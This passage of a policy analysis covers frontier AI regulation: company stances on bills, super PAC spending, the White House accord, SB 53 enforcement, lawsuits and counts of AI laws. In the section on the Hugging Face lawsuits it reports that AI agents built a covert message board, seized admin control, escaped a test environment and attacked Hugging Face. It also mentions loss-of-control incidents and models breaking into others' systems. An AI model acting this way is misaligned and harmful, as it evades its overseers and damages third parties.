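Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 fits the DuPont pattern well. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company was already publishing a safety framework and system cards, and argued that a law would stop rivals from dropping such practices to gain an edge. Anthropic said it would have preferred federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

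The table sets out the positions of four leading developers. A dash means that press coverage reports no clear position.

| Law, bill or code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Supported | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | — | Called it a positive step |
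| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Supported | Supported | — | — |
| Massachusetts evaluation rules, 2026 | Supports | Opposes | Opposes | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Circulated a narrower draft of its own | Supports | — | — |

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI. By September 2026 it was supporting the FRONTIER Act (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). That support is consistent with wanting a single rulebook, because the Act's July text would have blocked new state rules on the same duties. OpenAI's opposition in Massachusetts fits that aim too, since the state's evaluations would add costs that neither California nor Illinois imposes.

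Anthropic's position on Massachusetts is harder to explain by self-interest. The company would have to pay for an outside evaluation of its models every 120 days, while rivals would face the same rule only if they operated in the state. Perhaps Anthropic expects the rules to hurt competitors more, or values its reputation for caution. Its leaders may also simply think the evaluations are a good idea. But Anthropic has also circulated a federal draft that would preempt some state laws and that critics consider weak, so neither self-interest nor concern for safety fully explains its record.

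In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Hassabis modeled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Rubio-Licht reports that his essay led the three companies to discuss an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Whether such a body would forestall a law depends on whether Congress gave it legal powers. A voluntary body could only publish its disapproval, whereas FINRA can expel a firm from the business.

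### Lobbying and election spending

Companies that lobby Congress must report their spending every quarter. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported more than $24 million. The filings list the bills that a company's lobbyists discussed, but the company doesn't have to disclose which side it took or how much it spent on each bill.

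Election spending is easier to trace. In the 2026 midterms, two networks of super PACs (political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates) fought mostly over AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Public First, which has major backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

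Both networks accept some federal rules and differ mainly over whether those rules should override state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. The company said it didn't want to do nothing while large sums went to opponents of regulation.

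AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). The network also funded a group backing a candidate for governor of Florida. Innovation Council Action, a newer group that opposes regulation, pledged about $100 million.

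The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of election filings, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. By that count, the race accounted for 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

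Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future removed a legislator who had written a frontier AI law, but did not get an opponent of such laws in his place. Molly White, who runs the spending tracker, had argued that one junior member of Congress would have mattered little anyway, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates considering a position on AI (quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). That message was muddled, because a candidate could learn from the race that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in attacks but more money in support.

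In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost. Both networks supported Republicans, so these defeats partly reflect a bad year for the party.

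*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found a similar result in a larger count that also includes cryptocurrency groups. Cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides.

The money may still have had an effect. Helping a candidate in a safe seat doesn't change the result, but it may get a donor's calls returned. Outsiders can't easily observe that kind of influence, or a legislator's quiet decision not to sponsor a bill. But the spending didn't deter all strict legislation, since sponsors in Congress published three strict bills within a month of the election. In October, Altman himself said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

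### What voters want

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). More than half think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Numbers like these make it risky for a politician to oppose all regulation, but they are much less useful for choosing a bill. "Guardrails" could mean a published safety framework, a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence, and the 91% would include people who want any one of these. The figure also doesn't show how much delay or expense people would accept.

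A popular policy doesn't necessarily decide votes either. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) observed that candidates weren't definitively winning or losing on AI alone. In November, voters were often moved by a more local issue, AI data centers. They rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger about data centers had helped Democrats win Congress. A member can respond to that anger by opposing a data center without doing anything about dangerous models. Still, the result seems to have encouraged Democrats to go further. A month later, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described the party as turning its attention to dangerous models.

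Competition with China gives politicians a reason to hesitate over safety laws. The industry argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow American developers and help Chinese ones. Its campaigners sometimes invoke China without explicitly mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one such advertisement, by an arm of Leading the Future, for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate who won his primary. The ad praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

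The argument about competition with China supports a single national law better than no law. A well-designed federal statute would replace the fifty state regimes, and China itself requires developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. The argument is stronger against rules that could delay an American release by months, such as licensing.

### Credit for a bill, and the power to block one

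Legislators also want credit, and they get much more of it for their own bill than for voting for a colleague's. By the end of 2026, the Senate had separate AI safety efforts from Hawley and Blumenthal, from Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana, and from the Democrats Mark Warner, Maria Cantwell and Adam Schiff. Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. The main bipartisan talks were between Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had published her own framework.

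The many bills make the Senate look more ready to pass a law than it is. Each bill gives its sponsors something to announce, but the votes needed to pass it are divided among senators with a stake in other bills. Sponsors can combine their bills, as South Korean legislators did with 19 AI proposals, but then they have to share the credit.

Political scientists call anyone whose agreement is necessary for a new law a veto player. George Tsebelis's theory predicts that laws change less often when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. Suppose that six actors must agree to a federal bill and that each has an 80% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the bill's chance of passing is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With three actors, it would be about 51%.

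The decisions needed to pass a law depend on one another. When one party controls both chambers and the governorship, a deal among its leaders can settle most of them. Democrats had that control in Illinois, which helps explain how SB 315 passed in 16 days. Democratic control was not enough in California in 2024 because the governor disagreed with his party's legislators.

In the US Senate, the number of veto players depends on the procedure used to pass a bill. Sponsors who want to move quickly can ask for unanimous consent, which lets the chamber pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. This makes all 100 senators veto players. At about the time of the White House accord, a Republican senator objected and blocked Warner's AI safety bill (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer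 service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

President Trump was another obstacle. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he still opposed regulation. Republican senators therefore had little reason to work on a bill he might veto.

### Did the September crisis open a window?

Another political scientist, John Kingdon, argued that big policy changes tend to happen in short windows. A window opens when people see a problem as urgent at the same time as somebody has a workable solution ready and the politics are favorable. It closes when people turn to other issues or an election intervenes.

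In September 2026, hopes for an AI safety bill in Congress faded within a week, even though the problem was plainly urgent. After the summer's security incidents, an essay by Amodei on slowing the pace of frontier development had intensified the debate. On September 10, senators seemed likely to introduce a bill within about a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were divided over how far to go. By September 16, the window before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

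Kennedy's reaction that day shows how the calendar affected what legislators would attempt. He planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. He thought this was about the only idea that could pass soon. He said a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the session after them.

On Kingdon's account, the Senate had the urgent problem but lacked the other two conditions. It had many draft solutions but no agreement on one, and the politics were poor, with a hostile president and an election seven weeks away. Democrats who expected to win had another reason to wait, since they could hope to write a stronger bill in January. None of them is known to have given that reason, but it would have been a sensible one.

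Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May, before the summer's incidents. They had laws from California and New York to copy, support from two leading developers, and few people who could block the bill. The existing laws and the developers' support seem to have mattered more there than a crisis.

The crisis may have done more to change the content of federal bills than to speed them up. The leading bills of November and December are much stricter than the June draft. But the election came between the incidents and the new bills, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from the incidents and how much from the election.

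### The accord and the stalled talks

On September 29, six companies signed the White House accord, and news broke that the Senate talks had stalled. The timing alone does not show that the pledge killed the bill, though the theory of self-regulation would predict that it did.

The order of events counts against the simplest version of that story. Everett and Gold (2026) published *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* at 4:43 that morning, before the White House meeting. Cruz and Klobuchar had already told the reporters that the talks were at a standstill and their committee would not act before the election. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said he was frustrated. The senators' disagreements had surfaced 18 days earlier.

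The accord could still have affected the negotiations before it was signed. Companies and officials must have discussed it beforehand, and a senator who knew that a pledge was coming might have negotiated less hard. The public record neither supports this nor rules it out. The summer's incidents may also have caused both events, since they put pressure on Congress and the White House at the same time, and the White House could respond with a short document that needed no votes.

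The theory also suggests that the pledge gave the companies little protection from the Congress then sitting, since it could hardly make a bill less likely if Kennedy was right that one was nearly impossible in 2026. It could protect them more from the next Congress. Better evidence that the accord was displacing a law would be senators citing it in 2027 as their reason to vote no, or companies using it to argue that a bill is unnecessary. So far, the accord has not stopped members of Congress from proposing stricter bills than before.

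### Stepping stone or substitute

Connor Martin argues against the accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He used to help run the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, any agreement the committee makes with a company must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin thinks the accord fails that standard. It introduces its four layers of controls with the words "we believe each company should implement". He says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The companies used "will" mainly when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

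Martin's deeper objection is that, whether or not companies should slow down to work on safety, they will do so only if extra spending on safety pays off as well as extra spending on more capable models. Anthropic's leaked prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so even a company known for caution is under heavy pressure to sell more. The accord doesn't change these incentives. The deadlines companies accepted in December answer a little of Martin's criticism, because a missed date is verifiable, but they add no means of enforcement. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

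Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favorable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", although he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Four days earlier, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, had argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it preempted state laws and so avoided a costly patchwork. Readers who share his view may not mind much if the pledge replaces a law, particularly one that lets states add their own.

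Peter Wildeford's argument is the most useful for judging what pledges do over time, though he made it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, long before the accord. He sees pledges as a normal stage in making rules. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through industry associations, and regulators later based binding rules on them. Voluntary use shows legislators which practices work, so they are less likely to require something harmful or impossible.

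Wildeford also describes how the process can fail. Companies can withdraw their promises when attention fades. Google, for example, said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons, and dropped that commitment in 2025. Competition makes this worse. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others don't, and each fears that a rival will do it first. Aviation also had decades to turn practice into law, and Wildeford doubts there will be that much time for AI. He concludes that pledges deserve support but that binding rules will soon have to follow.

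In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) found that industries usually regulate themselves when they fear a law, but that governments tend to offer voluntary programs when they can't pass one. He says these programs may be "weak tools" for that situation. In 1993, for example, after President Clinton's proposed energy tax met fierce resistance, his administration turned to subsidies and voluntary programs on climate change. Lyon thinks this can make later laws harder to pass, because companies that expect a friendly voluntary program whenever a bill fails have more reason to fight the bill.

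The accord has features of both kinds. The companies had some reason to fear a law, but the president who sponsored the pledge did not want one. Duball read the pledge as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

The states offer the best evidence that voluntary commitments are a stepping stone to law. In May 2024, companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and 16 months later California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to do so. Senator Wiener presented the bill as a way to make voluntary commitments enforceable. Congress has not passed a comparable statute in the more than three years since the first White House commitments, though it might not have passed one even if the companies had promised nothing.

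A pledge can help a modest law pass while taking the place of a strict one. SB 53 may be an example. Companies already had frameworks, which made it easier to require them and perhaps easier for the governor to accept a bill without the audits and shutdown duties of SB 1047. The accord will provide a clearer test in the next Congress. Its signatories wrote that codifying its steps "may make sense", so sponsors could draft a bill that requires those steps and little else, and ask all six companies to support it.

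## What happens to a law between signature and enforcement

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and in November state Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a serious safety failure. But the front page of his complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are decades older than SB 53.

After a governor signs a law, it takes effect on a set date unless legislators postpone it. Officials have to write any rules the statute calls for and hire people to apply them. Companies then write compliance documents and submit reports. If a company breaks the law, an authority has to notice, investigate, and win or settle a case. Meanwhile, a company can ask a court to block the law, sometimes before it takes effect.

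| Law | When its duties apply | Penalties known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Since January 1, 2026 | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | From January 1, 2027 | Too early |
| SB 315, Illinois | From January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Too early |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | None |
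| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, after a delay | Too early |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Never; legislators replaced it in May 2026 | None |

### SB 53's first year

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. It published its plan on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Other developers have published frameworks, but nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate, because the state keeps no public list of the companies the law covers and few developers disclose their training compute.

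There is no public count of incidents either. Developers report critical safety incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymized summaries each year starting in 2027.

The first summary may contain very few incidents because SB 53 defines them narrowly. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but SB 53 may not have required it to report many of these cases.

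In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. The group said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that its safety report on the model had clarified it, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

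The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule a company wrote for itself. The state would have to prove that OpenAI violated the most reasonable reading of its framework. A company with a vaguely worded framework has an easier defense. The Attorney General has not publicly brought a case over the accusation.

### Why companies wrote a second framework

Anthropic now has two safety frameworks. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in addition to its Preparedness Framework.

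Anthropic said its voluntary policy would keep describing what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures instead of expanding it "to address every obligation we face".

A company also has a legal reason to keep its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy. Breaking any promise in the compliance document can lead to a penalty, and the company has to publicly justify material changes to it. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy three times between late February and late April 2026.

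The February revision was the largest. Anthropic had suggested that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and it dropped that commitment. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had always contained an escape clause, so the promise was never as firm as many people thought. They still think that dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerous model more likely.

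The table compares the voluntary policy after that revision with the compliance framework. A dash marks a promise that Anthropic's public description of the compliance framework does not mention.

| Promise | Voluntary policy | Compliance framework | Binding under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage chemical and biological risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manage radiological and nuclear risks | Removed in February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
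| Manage the risk of cyberattacks | Removed in February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Manage the risk of sabotage by a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect model weights | Yes, at the current level | Yes | Yes, as the framework describes it |
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes | — | No, but the law separately requires summaries for the state |
| Match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar | Yes | — | No |
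| Have an outsider review compliance with the policy's main procedures each year | Yes | — | No |
| Meet the goals in a public safety roadmap | As goals, with "no hard commitments" | — | No |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Dropped in February 2026 | — | No |

The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk, but the voluntary policy promises more about how Anthropic will manage them. SB 53 made a difference on cyberattacks because Anthropic still had a legal duty to follow a framework that covered them after removing them from its voluntary policy. A few months after that removal, Anthropic's own models broke into other organizations' systems. The law did not preserve the promise to pause, which was the commitment closest to the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risks are too high.

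The law still partly covers the voluntary policy, because SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic can't claim to have met a roadmap goal that it missed, though it can openly abandon one.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this days later from Hugging Face.

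Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so LASST had to rely on other laws. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute and that doing so was also an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes the complaint's account of the events. Agents turned an internal software tool into a covert message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by May 26, and took administrator control of the tool on June 26. OpenAI shut it down on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 10.

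That history matters because the computer crime statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the company knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either had actual knowledge or were willfully blind (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The fact that the tests resumed so soon is probably among LASST's better evidence.

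LASST also has to show that it was harmed itself, although its own systems were not hacked. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The state's lawsuit followed on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which comes close to describing a breach of SB 53. The front page does not cite SB 53, but that law could still play a part in the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of almost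 any other statute as an unlawful business practice.

The state has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides for financial penalties, but Bonta also wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models. The older laws allow that, and courts have decades of experience with them.

The fines are harder to compare because the total depends on what counts as a violation. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). If each of 80 loss-of-control cases counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If a court instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, OpenAI would owe $250 million.

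Bonta's investigation also shows how much a regulator depends on the company it is investigating. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces. Other labs have reported similar incidents, but that is a weak defense if OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

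On November 12, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking a freeze on the development of the most advanced models. No court had ruled on the suit when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported it. Judges would have to decide whether a general law on business practices allows them to stop a line of research that legislators have chosen to regulate through disclosure.

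### Companies that sue the states

xAI has challenged AI laws in at least three states. On December 29, 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, the company sued in federal court to block it. AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models. It is a modest law, and the state had not enforced it when Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, analyzed the case.

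The company argues that AB 2013 is too vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets. It also argues that making a company publish information violates its right to free speech under the First Amendment. The free-speech argument matters most for AI safety, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 also require companies to publish information.

Much depends on how strictly the courts examine AB 2013. The company wants the strictest test, which would require California to show that it had a compelling reason for the law and had tailored it narrowly to that reason. California wants the most lenient test, which would require only a reasonable connection between the disclosure and a legitimate aim. The trial court chose an intermediate test and refused to block the law while the case continued, and the company appealed.

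Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a lawyer at LASST who expects the courts to side with California. LASST isn't neutral, since it filed a brief supporting the state, but the company has already lost the first round. A broad ruling for the company would mainly threaten SB 53's publication duties. The duties to follow a framework and protect whistleblowers should be easier for the state to defend because they regulate what a company does.

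A company can benefit from a lawsuit before any final ruling. While xAI appeals, a federal appeals court has paused Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence order.

### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado enacted the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. The law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Companies that built or used AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions would have had to assess its effects, make disclosures and reduce the risk of discrimination.

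Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in 2025, so they postponed it to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block it. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The court suspended enforcement. In his December 2025 order, President Trump had asked federal lawyers to bring this kind of challenge.

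In May, legislators replaced the law with SB 26-189. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the new law is much less demanding, and the state's attorney general has to write rules before enforcing it. No company ever had to comply with the 2024 law. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but legislators and the governor had been trying to change the 2024 law long before xAI sued.

Colorado enacted an AI law in 2024, but by mid-2026 the state had a weaker law, and officials had not yet been able to enforce either version. A researcher who counted enacted laws in 2024 would have counted the original as a success.

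### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU also delayed its rules for high-risk AI through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would have applied from August 2, 2026, but now start on December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Two groups of rules in the AI Act were delayed, the first by 16 months and the second by 12. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so companies originally had two years to prepare for the first group and now have three years and four months.

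The delay came partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Industry had also pressed for more time. A company can reasonably object to certifying a product against a standard that doesn't exist yet, but if legislators keep waiting for perfect standards, they may never apply the rules.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties cover far fewer companies than Colorado's law or the EU's high-risk rules, and most of the leading developers had signed the Code of Practice. Colorado's law and the high-risk rules had many more opponents because they would have affected many ordinary employers and lenders.

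### The AI Office's first four months

Since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission has not announced any fines or ordered any company to withdraw a model. The office may have privately requested documents or access to models.

Four months is too short to judge the office. The Commission has to let a company respond before fining it, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

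Other technology laws took much longer to produce a major penalty. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and the French regulator fined Google €50 million about eight months later. California could enforce its consumer privacy law from July 2020 but announced its first settlement, with the retailer Sephora, almost 26 months later. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025. It fined X, which had been subject to the law's strictest duties for about 27 months.

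If the Commission moved at the pace it did with X, it would first fine a general-purpose model developer in late 2028. The lack of a penalty in California is not unusual either, because SB 53 is eleven months old.

### How to measure enforcement

Researchers can start measuring enforcement before the first penalty. The table gives six indicators.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What can mislead |
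|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full-time staff who work on frontier models, divided by the number of covered developers | An office's total staff may mostly do other work |
| Budget | Annual spending on enforcing the law | A single large lawsuit can use up most of it |
| Inspections | Checks that the regulator started without a complaint, per covered developer per year | A check of paperwork counts the same as a test of a model |
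| Reports received | Incidents reported, divided by all incidents known from any source | A narrow legal definition keeps the number low |
| Penalties | Number and total value of final penalties | Few penalties can mean good compliance or poor detection |
| Time to first action | Months from the start of enforcement powers to the first public order, lawsuit or fine | Private warnings don't count, even if they work |

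Researchers should calculate the reporting rate both for all incidents and for those the law requires developers to report. The first rate shows how much the state learns, and the second shows whether the developer obeyed the law. Suppose a developer had 80 loss-of-control incidents and reported four to the state. Its first rate would be 5%. But if only five of the 80 met the legal definition, and the four it reported were among them, its second rate would be 80%.

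Penalties are the easiest of these to count but the hardest to interpret. Their number depends on three things:

penalties = breaches × share detected × share of detected breaches penalized

Suppose that companies in one state commit four breaches a year, and the regulator detects two and penalizes one. In a second state, companies commit 40 breaches a year, but the regulator has few staff, so it detects only two (5%) and penalizes one. The two states have identical penalty records, although companies in the second break the law ten times as often.

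Random inspections can help tell the two states apart. If inspectors check *n* randomly chosen duties and find no breaches, they can be about 95% confident that the true breach rate is below roughly 3/*n*, as long as *n* is fairly large and a check would reveal a breach. After 30 clean checks, the breach rate is probably below 10%. After only five, it could still be as high as 45%.

No company has been penalized under SB 53, but without routine inspections, that is weak evidence that companies are complying. Illinois's outside audits, which start in 2028, should provide better evidence.

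## Counting bills, laws and the time between them

Most published figures on AI legislation use a bill or a law as the unit of measurement. Researchers count bills and laws, and measure what share of bills become law and how long that takes. For 2025, counts of new state AI laws range from 3 to 159, mostly because the organizations counting them define "AI law" differently.

### What counts as an AI law

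Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the lawmaking chapter of its annual AI Index, uses the simplest rule for state laws, counting any whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". By that rule, states passed 150 AI laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. Anyone can repeat the search, but it misses laws that describe the technology in other words.

MultiState, a company that tracks state bills for clients, counted 144 AI laws for 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Its broad definition includes facial recognition, self-driving vehicles, study committees and budget items. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, leaves out laws that cover only government or a single industry. Its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), last updated in October 2025, lists seven laws in four states, three of them from 2025.

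The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, counts AI bills on subjects from elections and deepfakes to health care and workforce training. Its 2025 count exceeded 1,200 bills, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that 589 of the 2025 bills focused on the private sector, up from 86 in 2023. Before the end of 2025, an NCSL official put the number of new laws at about 100, according to PYMNTS (2025). By March 20, 2026, NCSL had found more than 800 bills for that year in 44 states and Washington, DC, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

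Two other counts are useful for comparison. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports figures from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

| Source | State AI laws in 2025 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP | 3, by early October | Laws on private companies across many industries |
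| Future of Privacy Forum | 20, including bills passed but not yet signed | Bills that could affect private companies' AI |
| NCSL | About 100, before the year ended | AI bills on a wide range of subjects |
| MultiState | 144 | Anything related to AI, broadly defined |
| Stanford HAI | 150 | Laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" |
| Brennen | 159 | AI laws, with another 37 on data centers counted separately |

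The choice of source also affects the measured trend. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 131 state laws in the previous edition of its chapter, while MultiState counted 99. The count therefore rose by 15% in 2025 on Stanford's figures, assuming Stanford has not revised its 2024 figure, and by 45% on MultiState's.

For national laws, the AI Index uses a different method. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), software searches legislatures' websites for terms such as "machine learning", and analysts check the results by hand and with AI. A law with several AI provisions counts once. From 2016 to 2025, the United States passed 25 such laws, the most in the G20, followed by South Korea with 17, while China passed one. None of the American laws counted is a national law on frontier models, because the United States doesn't have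 one. The ranking of countries does not include the EU, whose AI Act covers more frontier models than any American law.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has the broadest database. It holds over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organizations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) explains that government contacts and OECD experts submit the entries, so a country whose official reports diligently can look more active than its neighbors. Some initiatives are neither laws nor rules, such as the database itself, which has its own entry, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025).

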